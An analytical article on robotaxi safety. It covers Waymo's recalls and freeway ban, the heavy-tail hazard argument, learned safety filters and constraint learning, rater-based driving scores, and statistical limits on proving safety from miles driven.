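Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent remedy, it narrowed their operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This temporary measure requires Waymo to know where and when a flood is likely, but the car doesn't have to judge how deep the water is.

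A month later, on 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory, Waymo told the city's newspaper, AJC (2026). An empty Waymo got stuck, and a passenger in another Waymo said it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo said that weather service alerts were only one of its inputs, but it did not answer the newspaper's question about floods from other causes, such as a burst water main. Waymo suspended service in six southern cities, which the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* lists as Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin.

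### Freeway work zones and a police traffic break

In April 2026 six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven more drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, while those in the Bay Area failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

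"Don't enter a closed lane" is another easy rule to write. Waymo's remedy addressed both stated causes. New software improved recognition of work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. The company also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

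On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, and video showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A spokesperson told KQED that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

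The June repair therefore did not fully work. Neither the company nor the state has published the cause of the November entries, so outsiders cannot tell whether the old fault returned or the cars met a kind of closure that the new software didn't cover. They haven't published the cause of the traffic-break incident either, so it is unclear whether the car recognised the break. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", noted that the work-zone entries caused no collisions or injuries, and paused freeway rides in its other markets too. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

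### Short rules were not enough

Failure to think of a rule explains little about these incidents, though it seems the easiest to remove of the five obstacles to stating a requirement. Anyone could have written down in advance that a car should stay stopped for a school bus, keep out of closed lanes and avoid deep water. The recorded failures mostly occurred because the driving system did not recognise that a rule applied or gave priority to something else.

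Adding rules can make it harder to decide which rule takes priority. Five rules form 10 pairs that might conflict, while 100 rules form 4,950. Most pairs will never clash on the road, but someone has to find those that do. Waymo's features for making way for buses had caused no such failure until the August 2025 release, when a change to the prediction software brought them into conflict with the duty to stay stopped.

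### Can companies fix the failures one at a time?

Robotaxi companies treat each failure as a chance to improve the whole fleet. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in less than two weeks, while a person who learns from a mistake teaches few other drivers. Improvements can also come from data instead of a written rule. In December 2025 Waymo met with the Austin school district to review data collection on buses' light patterns, and said its software had already improved (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). The risk should keep falling if the number of ways to fail is limited and each repair lasts.

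The engineer Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for almost 30 years, doubts that this will be enough. His 2018 paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, argues that some hazards are common, but many others, the heavy tail, may each be extremely rare and still add up to a large share of the risk. A company can't fix these rare hazards one at a time quickly enough, because its cars encounter most of them only after driving enormous distances.

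Suppose one fleet faces 100 hazards and meets each of them once per million miles. Another faces 100,000 hazards and meets each once per billion miles. Both fleets meet a hazard every 10,000 miles on average, so their records look equally bad at the start. Assume that each meeting causes a failure, and that the company permanently fixes a hazard the first time it appears. If there are $N$ hazards, each met at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the expected failure rate after $m$ miles is

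$$R(m) = N\lambda e^{-\lambda m}$$

The factor $e^{-\lambda m}$ is the chance that the fleet has not yet met a particular hazard.

| Miles driven | Failures per million miles, 100 common hazards | Failures per million miles, 100,000 rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 million | 37 | 99.9 |
| 10 million | 0.005 | 99 |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 90 |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 37 |

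In October 2025 NHTSA estimated that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, a company facing the common hazards would have almost finished its repairs after five weeks, or 10 million miles. A company facing the rare ones would have made about 9,500 separate repairs after about a year, or 100 million miles, but reduced its failure rate by only a tenth.

A larger fleet finds rare hazards sooner, but it also has more failures in the process. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn another set of oddities into regular problems. Ten cars may do well enough by not hitting things. A hundred will encounter wet concrete and vehicles being towed, and a thousand will often encounter confusing situations that people can "muddle through". One example is a Waymo that couldn't handle a road closure caused by a grass fire,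 so a police officer had to get in and move the car.

The calculation assumes that each repair removes only one hazard. Suppose instead that the 100,000 rare hazards belong to 100 families of 1,000, and that a repair for one hazard works for its whole family. The fleet then meets each family once per million miles, and its risk falls as quickly as in the column for common hazards. A rule about grass fires might not help with a gas leak, but a policy trained on many kinds of road closure might handle both. The dispute depends largely on how far repairs generalise and whether they create new faults, as the August 2025 release did.

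Waymo's record contains evidence both for and against the view that missing rules can be added. Waymo reported 13 work-zone entries between 11 April and 18 May, while California officials have cited three since freeway driving resumed in late June. The repair may have prevented many entries, but a firm comparison would need the freeway miles driven in each period and a complete count of entries. The school bus update dealt with one cause but could not prevent the remote agent's wrong answer.

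These cases are weaker evidence for a tail of exotic hazards, because school buses, roadworks and heavy rain are all common. Koopman himself criticises companies for failing to prepare for foreseeable events, and notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, has mentioned wildfires since 2020. The cases do support the idea that a common hazard can have many rare variants. A road closure may be marked by a sign in Phoenix and by cones in San Francisco, and a car that handles one may miss the other.

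### Stopping, pulling over or asking for help

A car might not need a separate rule for every rare hazard if it could detect that something was wrong and fall back on a cautious response. Such a response would cover hazards that nobody had listed, which is necessary when the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail.

But the usual fallbacks played a part in several of these failures. Cruise's car dragged the woman because it was pulling over. The Atlanta passenger said her Waymo first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, and a staff member had to reverse it out remotely. In Austin the car stopped and asked a person, who gave the wrong answer. Staying put also caused trouble in December 2025, when Waymos froze during a large power failure in San Francisco and blocked other cars, Claims Journal reported.

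Successful fallbacks rarely make the news, so fallbacks may still prevent far more harm than they cause. But a safety argument that relies on them needs evidence that the car can determine when each one is safe.

### Rare failures and total risk

A reader of Koopman's newsletter argued that it may be worth accepting automated cars that do worse in a few unusual situations if they cause many fewer deaths and injuries overall. Human drivers also speed and roll through stop signs every day. Koopman replied that it would take years to learn the net effect at scale. In the meantime, he expected people to compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident. He granted that this might not be the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds, but thought society would demand it.

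The reader's argument is sound if total harm is lower, because rare hazards, however many there are, affect overall risk only through the harm they add. Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and none of its work-zone entries injured anyone. California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways because of a specific danger to construction workers.

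## Learning what counts as unsafe from examples and ratings

Where engineers can't write a safety rule, as with traffic breaks, some researchers propose learning it from data. They train a network to mark situations or actions as dangerous, using recordings of careful drivers, images that people have labelled safe or unsafe, or scores from human raters. A safety filter can enforce the network's output in place of a formula, or engineers can use that output to train and grade the driving policy.

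A safety argument of this kind can rely on a learned definition of danger instead of a written one, but it needs evidence that the learned definition is correct, including in situations that the training data did not contain.

### Inferring constraints from what drivers avoid

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from the opportunities that good drivers pass up. If driving across a verge would save ten seconds and nobody does it, something probably forbids it. The method alternates between two steps. A planner searches for the policy that best achieves the driver's goal, such as arriving quickly, without violating the currently estimated constraint. A classifier then compares this policy with the recorded drivers and updates the estimate to penalise whatever the policy does and the drivers don't.

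*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method recovers every state from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures the drivers meant to avoid. For example, if the drivers' rule is "don't hit the tree" and we ignore steering, a car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. A good driver heading for the tree at that speed is never closer than that, so the recordings contain no such states and the method forbids them along with the collision.

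This is useful because a filter has to act before that point. But the learned constraint depends on the vehicle in the recordings. A loaded lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. A constraint learned from cars would let the lorry come within 30 metres of the tree, which is too close for it to stop.

*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied inverse constraint learning to drone recordings of real traffic. It learned a function $\phi(s, s')$ that is low when the change from state $s$ to state $s'$ is typical of the recorded drivers and high when it is unusual. A planner then looked for efficient paths that kept $\phi$ at or below 0.05 and obeyed written limits on speed, acceleration and distance. The function was trained on recordings from an urban intersection and tested, without retraining, on recordings from a roundabout and a motorway.

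The planned paths broke the learned rule 0.00% of the time, but this is weak evidence of safety because the researchers graded the planner with the same function it had to satisfy. The paths violated the paper's "collision constraint", a written minimum gap of 10 metres to the vehicle in front, at rates of 4.7% on the roundabout and 4.6% on the motorway. Some of these violations may be harmless, since cars in a slow queue stand closer together than that. They still show that a path can satisfy the learned rule and break one that the researchers thought necessary. The experiment used recordings of real vehicles, but no car drove the planned paths.

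Recordings also may not show why drivers acted as they did. Suppose 97 drivers pass a parked van at 40 km/h, and three slow to 15 km/h because they can see a child's feet beneath it. A drone records the positions and speeds of the cars but not the feet. Both speeds then look acceptable beside a parked van, so the learned constraint allows 40 km/h even when a child is there. Conversely, if drivers avoid a lane because it has a pothole, the method may classify the lane as dangerous. Recorded drivers also break traffic rules, and the method may learn to allow these violations.

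*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and has the program request the ones that would reduce its uncertainty most. Better-chosen demonstrations would help with the pothole, because an expert could show that the lane is usable. But they wouldn't reveal the child's feet unless the program also received camera images.

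### Latent safety filters

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced a filter that learns to recognize danger from images. It is built on a world model, which learns to predict how a scene will develop given the vehicle's actions. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state. Another network predicts the next latent state $z'$ after an action $a$.

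People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns from them a margin function $\ell(z)$, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. But a filter that waited for $\ell$ to turn negative would act too late. It needs to know which states lead unavoidably to failure, and finds them by working backwards with the safety Bellman equation:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

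The value $V(z)$ is the worst margin that lies ahead if the system always takes its best available action. Suppose a car is sliding towards a barrier, and the crash has a margin of −1. Just before the crash, the car is undamaged and its margin is 0.5, but every action leads to the crash, so its value is −1. A moment earlier, the margin is 0.6. Braking would lead to a state with a value of 0.4, and holding the speed would lead to the state with a value of −1. The value is therefore 0.4, and the car can still avoid the crash if it brakes.

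Nakamura and colleagues train a network to approximate $V$ inside the world model, so the robot needn't fail any more often in reality. At run time, the filter applies a simple rule:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{policy}} & \text{if } V(z') > \varepsilon \\ a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z'$ is the state the world model predicts after the policy's action, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the action with the highest value, and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin for error.

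The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated toy car that moved at 1 m/s around a single obstacle. Using images and the car's heading, the filter kept the car safe in 240 of the 250 trials that started from a state where it could stay safe. A similar filter that received the car's exact position did so in 246. The researchers then tested the filter on a real robot arm, where it had to stop sweets from spilling out of an open bag. A policy that had learned a bad grip spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills lost a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a policy with a good grip.

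The same filter worked on bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of bag made of stiffer material. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar, but that the world model couldn't predict how they would move. Similarly, a road can look familiar but have much less grip.

The filter also leaves the policy alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and Man, 2025) shows that simply replacing this abrupt switch with the smooth correction of a control barrier function doesn't work, partly because the learned values are inaccurate for the actions an ordinary policy proposes.

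### What the guarantee covers

The classifier, the world model and the value function are all learned approximations, and Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances". If all three were exact, the filter would have the same kind of guarantee as one based on a formula, which is that from any state with a positive value, there is always an action that keeps the value positive. Even an exact value function would guarantee only that, in the future the world model predicts, the robot avoids what the classifier labels as failure.

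The encoder limits this guarantee further. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if the encoder compresses a safe scene and an unsafe one into the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike. A written specification has the same problem when it leaves out a quantity that matters. The encoder probably keeps much more detail than a list of positions and speeds, but nobody can tell from the latent state which details it dropped. In hardware experiments, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found cases where the latent state did not reveal whether the system was currently safe, and others where it revealed a failure but couldn't be used to predict one.

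### Missing failures and wrong predictions

A world model needs some examples of failure to predict it. Nakamura and colleagues provided them by spilling sweets 150 times, but researchers can't stage collisions with pedestrians. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulation in which a toy car drove into a dangerous area that the training data did not cover. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place instead, so a filter relying on that prediction would have allowed the move.

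An uncertainty-aware latent safety filter treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. It uses several networks trained to predict the next latent state and measures how much their predictions disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter counts the state as a failure, even if the classifier labels it safe. In 1,000 simulated attempts by a robot arm to pull a block from a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. The uncertainty-aware filter also reduced failures on a real robot arm playing Jenga.

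A version that learned only from successful attempts failed 28% of the time, which suggests that detecting novelty does not fully replace examples of failure. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) presents a method meant to learn constraints without unsafe examples, but tests it on a quadcopter and a swimmer, not on cars.

Several networks can also agree on a wrong prediction if they learned from the same data. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated toy car and then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and filters that relied on such indirect signals let the car crash. Cao and Bansal's own filter, which steered the car away in time, compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder derives from the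 next image. When the error grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them.

This method depends on the error appearing early enough for the car to respond. A car that starts to slide well before a bend can slow down, but one that hits ice in the middle of the bend may have no safe action left.

### Filters that accept new constraints

An ordinary latent filter has to be retrained for each new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a failure with a picture while the robot is running. The filter measures how similar the current scene is to the picture and keeps the two sufficiently different. Of the starting states from which a simulated toy car could stay safe, the filter kept it safe in 92.4%. It also kept objects swept by a real robot arm out of whichever area the picture showed. The filter works only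 for pictures the world model was trained on, so a photograph of a new kind of road closure might not be enough.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give a safety filter written instructions such as "avoid the milk box". They tested it only on simulated robot arms. With camera images and language as input, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of runs when the arm was moving an object, and from 84% to 72% when it was wiping a table. However, the filter also reduced success at moving the object from 100% to 40%.

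Tabbara and colleagues still used the simulator's exact distances to define a collision during training. They tested whether eleven vision-language models could recognise failures instead. The model with the highest overall accuracy detected 56.4% of the failures, and two models detected none. If a similar model judged traffic scenes, an instruction to stay behind a traffic break would help only when the model recognised the break.

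None of these latent filters has controlled a road vehicle in the experiments described. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) extends the hardware tests to a humanoid robot avoiding obstacles. The results are good evidence that a robot can learn to avoid failures that nobody has defined with a formula, but they give little indication of how often such a filter would miss a hazard in city traffic.

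### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration can set a learned filter's threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose engineers take 99 recorded drives that they did not use for training and score each by how uncertain the world model was. They set the threshold at the 95th smallest score. If the next drive comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of scores.

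Seo and colleagues use a version of this to limit false alarms in familiar conditions. Their method doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar conditions, because they have no examples of those to calibrate on. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate on examples of failure, so that the similarity measure recognises at least a chosen share of them, such as 90%. Their guarantee doesn't cover the value function, whose errors they assume are small.

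Both guarantees require future cases to resemble the calibration set, an assumption that statisticians call exchangeability. A threshold calibrated on dry summer drives in Phoenix has no guarantee for snow in Denver. The guarantees also hold only on average, so a filter that recognises 90% of hazards overall might recognise far fewer of those involving wheelchair users.

Cao and Bansal use an adaptive version that widens the range of states considered whenever a prediction error falls outside it. In its basic form, this keeps the long-run share of such errors near a target even if conditions change. But they also cap the range to prevent excessive caution, and their guarantee for the capped version again assumes that new drives resemble the calibration set. Controlling the long-run share also doesn't rule out an error at a critical moment, such as when a child steps into the road.

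### Most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 100,000 moments of driving, and a detector catches 99% of hazards but raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary moments. Over 10 million moments, it would catch 99 of 100 hazards and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

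If the filter ran ten times a second with a 1% false alarm rate, it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For half the alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. Engineers could require an alarm to persist for several checks, but this helps less if a shadow looks like a person in all of them. They could also match the response to the harm a mistake could do. Easing off the accelerator does little harm if the alarm is false, but braking hard on a motorway could cause a crash.

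The experiments already show some of this drawback. In the block-pulling task, the uncertainty-aware filter replaced 37.7% of the policy's actions, compared with 7.2% for the ordinary filter, and the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. That may be acceptable for a robot arm, which can usually pause safely.

### Rating the driving

People can often recognise bad driving that they could not have defined in advance. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset that uses such judgements to grade end-to-end policies. Its 4,021 recordings show situations that together make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as animals in the road or a cyclist losing control.

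A rater marks the moment when the car has to make a decision and chooses three possible paths for the next five seconds, at least one of which must be good. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, but can deduct more when several faults occur together.

The rater feedback score compares a policy's plan with these paths three and five seconds ahead. A plan that stays within a set tolerance of a path receives that path's rating $s$. Otherwise, its score is

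$$s \times 0.1^{\,r-1}$$

where $r$ is the plan's distance from the path divided by the tolerance, using whichever ratio is larger, lengthwise or sideways. The plan keeps its best score from the three paths at each time, and the final score is the average over the two times, with a minimum of 4. At 40 km/h or more, the lengthwise tolerance after three seconds is 4 metres. A plan 5 metres ahead of a path rated 10 would therefore score 10 × 0.1^0.25, or 5.6, at that time.

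This method can reward several sensible responses to the same situation, whereas the usual measure rewards only closeness to what the recorded driver did. The two measures were only mildly correlated across 19 submitted systems. However, the score has serious gaps as evidence of safety. A plan that ends 3 metres beyond a good path receives full marks, even if those 3 metres put the car on a pedestrian crossing. A harmless plan that no rater considered can receive the same 4 points as one that causes a crash. Under the basic deductions, a path with one safety fault keeps 8 points, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Because the plan isn't carried out, the score also can't show how other road users would react.

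Raters may also disagree. One might deduct points for passing a cyclist too closely, and another for waiting behind the cyclist. If they rate the same path 4 and 10, the average of 7 represents neither opinion. Common criteria should reduce such differences, but Xu and colleagues do not report how often their raters agreed. Engineers could use the strictest rating, but the policy might then hesitate in traffic, so someone still has to decide how much caution is reasonable.

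Raters can agree and still be wrong, partly because they can see what happened next. If a child stayed on the kerb in the recording, driving past at 40 km/h may look safe, even though a careful driver would have slowed down in case the child ran out. A learned evaluator, such as the Critic that Waymo uses to assess driving, could reproduce this bias if its training labels contained it.

Ratings can also serve as a training reward. Poutine, which was trained this way, scored 7.99 on Waymo's benchmark, while AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. The systems also used different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. After a policy has been trained for high ratings, a high rating is weaker evidence that it drives safely, because it may also have learned to make errors that raters overlook.

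*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids disagreement between raters by generating preferences automatically. It trains an end-to-end policy on pairs of paths, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The worse path may be very close to the human driver's but fail NAVSIM's automatic checks, which cover collisions and leaving the road. This teaches the policy a distinction that plain imitation misses, since stopping a metre too late can be much worse than stopping a metre too early. The policy scored 90.0 on the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. Because written rules produce the preferences, they are consistent but don't reflect anything the rules leave out.

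## Arguing from miles driven

Anyone who relies on a learned definition of danger has to show that the definition is correct. Counting crashes avoids that problem. If a fleet hurts fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, this counts in its favour even if nobody can define careful driving or explain how the network makes its decisions. But serious crashes are rare, so collecting enough evidence about them takes a very long time.

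### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, the fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate $\lambda$ would have only a 5% chance of doing the same:

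$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND Corporation, applied this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. The test takes longer when human drivers are safer. A comment on Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* uses a higher US rate of 1.26, which reduces the distance to 238 million miles.

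The 95% means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would fail the test 95% of the time, but a fleet that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safer.

Each death during the test increases the miles required. With one death the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3, so at RAND's rate the fleet would need 435 or 578 million miles. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, showing that it was lower at all would take about 5 billion miles. Measuring a rate near the human one to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone.

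Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, pointed out on a mailing list for safety engineers that the aerospace researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli had reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They considered flight software that must not fail catastrophically more than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, testing it would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. They also argued that engineers can't avoid the problem by running several separately written programs, because showing that the programs fail independently would take too much testing. Mobileye's plan to validate its perception subsystems separately depends on the same kind of independence.

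Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in the same year that a record without failures is weak evidence of future reliability. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is only about even.

### Adding prior evidence

Road tests are rarely the only evidence. Engineers may also have verified a braking controller or a safety filter before the car's first trip. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with the test results, but the assessor must normally give a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can justify those probabilities in detail. When there are few or no deaths, the conclusion depends heavily on these guesses.

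Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the death rate is no higher than some engineering goal $\varepsilon$. The method then considers every set of probabilities consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If there are no deaths, the worst case puts the assessor's remaining doubt just above the rate $\lambda$ that the test is meant to rule out, where it is hardest to detect. Reaching 95% confidence then takes

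$$n = \frac{1}{\lambda - \varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

miles, where the 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5.

Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to conclude that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, well above RAND's figure. Prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of driving, but only if it justifies that 90% confidence.

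Under the same theorem, a single death would raise the number of miles the first assessor needs from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the assessor's prior allows for the car being so safe that a death is almost impossible, and a death is strong evidence against that.

### Waymo's record

RAND's study was about evidence collected before cars go on sale. Waymo's cars have since driven, without a human driver, almost as many miles as RAND's 275 million, many of them in its taxi service. This record can help show whether the service is safe, but Waymo could not have used it to justify starting the service.

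*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million of these miles. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies, and estimates human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data for the same places, road types and vehicle types. Waymo's rate was significantly lower than the human rate for all three outcomes compared: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag inflated, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death.

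The study also divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the injury crash rate was 96% lower than for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Rates were also significantly lower for injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles or a single vehicle. No crash type had a significantly higher rate.

Waymo publishes data through June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that the company expressed its results as crashes avoided for the first time. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%. This implies 58 expected crashes (55 / 0.9482) and three actual ones. The same calculation gives the other rows below. The intervals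 treat the expected numbers as exact.

| Crashes with | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only three serious crashes, the data support a reduction of at least 85% in such crashes if the benchmark is right.

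The reductions vary by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the expected number was 169 and Waymo had 88, a reduction of only 48%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The difference ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very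 little.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to expect a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in roughly six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

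Waymo's count of three serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three were fatal. A fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, and two or fewer about 6% of the time. Neither result would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The count could also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

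Waymo's cars are still likely to be involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, since they have so many fewer serious ones. But this assumes that deaths fall roughly in line with serious injuries. A rare fault that usually killed someone could increase deaths without much effect on the total number of serious injuries.

Koopman judged that Waymo's record on deaths at about 100 million miles was roughly comparable with that of human drivers, but warned that there was far too little data. Koopman divided each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. Waymo had been in two fatal crashes, one with three vehicles and one with seven, so its share was 0.33 plus 0.14, or 0.47 deaths. Koopman compared this with 0.63, but that is the probability that human drivers would have at least one fatal crash in 100 million miles. The expected number of fatal crashes is one, so the comparison was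 somewhat better for Waymo than Koopman suggested, though two crashes are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Other companies

A comparable calculation isn't possible for most of Waymo's competitors. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Teoh and colleagues found 53 crash reports from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and judged that 10 might have been worth reporting to the police. Without Zoox's mileage, outsiders cannot convert these counts into crash rates.

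Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin by January 2026. The website Electrek calculated that this was one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers (Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*). But the reported crashes included backing into objects at 1 and 2 mph, which many people would never report. In Waymo's data, 41% of reported collisions between vehicles or with objects changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Electrek's figure is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous Tesla's cars are.

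A clean record over so short a distance would not prove much either. Waymo's benchmark for Austin puts human drivers at 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Under the zero-event formula, a fleet would have to drive about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it is better than that. Data from June 2026 contained no robotaxi crash that was Tesla's fault, but Developments Today's *A clean crash record can hide a smaller story* attributes this to how little the cars were driving.

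Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares types of crash, so it doesn't need mileage. Crashes while turning across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This method can include every company, but it can't show whether any company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do.

### Changing software

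The argument from miles driven uses a fleet's past record to conclude that it will be safe in the future. It assumes that today's software drives like the software that produced the record, that the cars will meet similar conditions, that the human benchmark is fair, that the crash count is complete, and that crashes measure the harm people care about.

Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update could invalidate the evidence from earlier miles. Waymo's August 2025 release, which led cars to drive past stopped school buses, shows this concern is realistic. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology, and that dividing the miles by version would make the results less certain. Much of the record is also recent. The total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the cars drove more than a third of the current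 total in the following six months.

At that pace, they cover nearly 4 million miles a week and have two or three injury crashes. If an update doubled the injury crash rate, the company could probably detect the change within a couple of months. Serious crashes have happened about once every 90 million miles, or once in five months at the current pace, so a doubling of that rate could go unnoticed for years.

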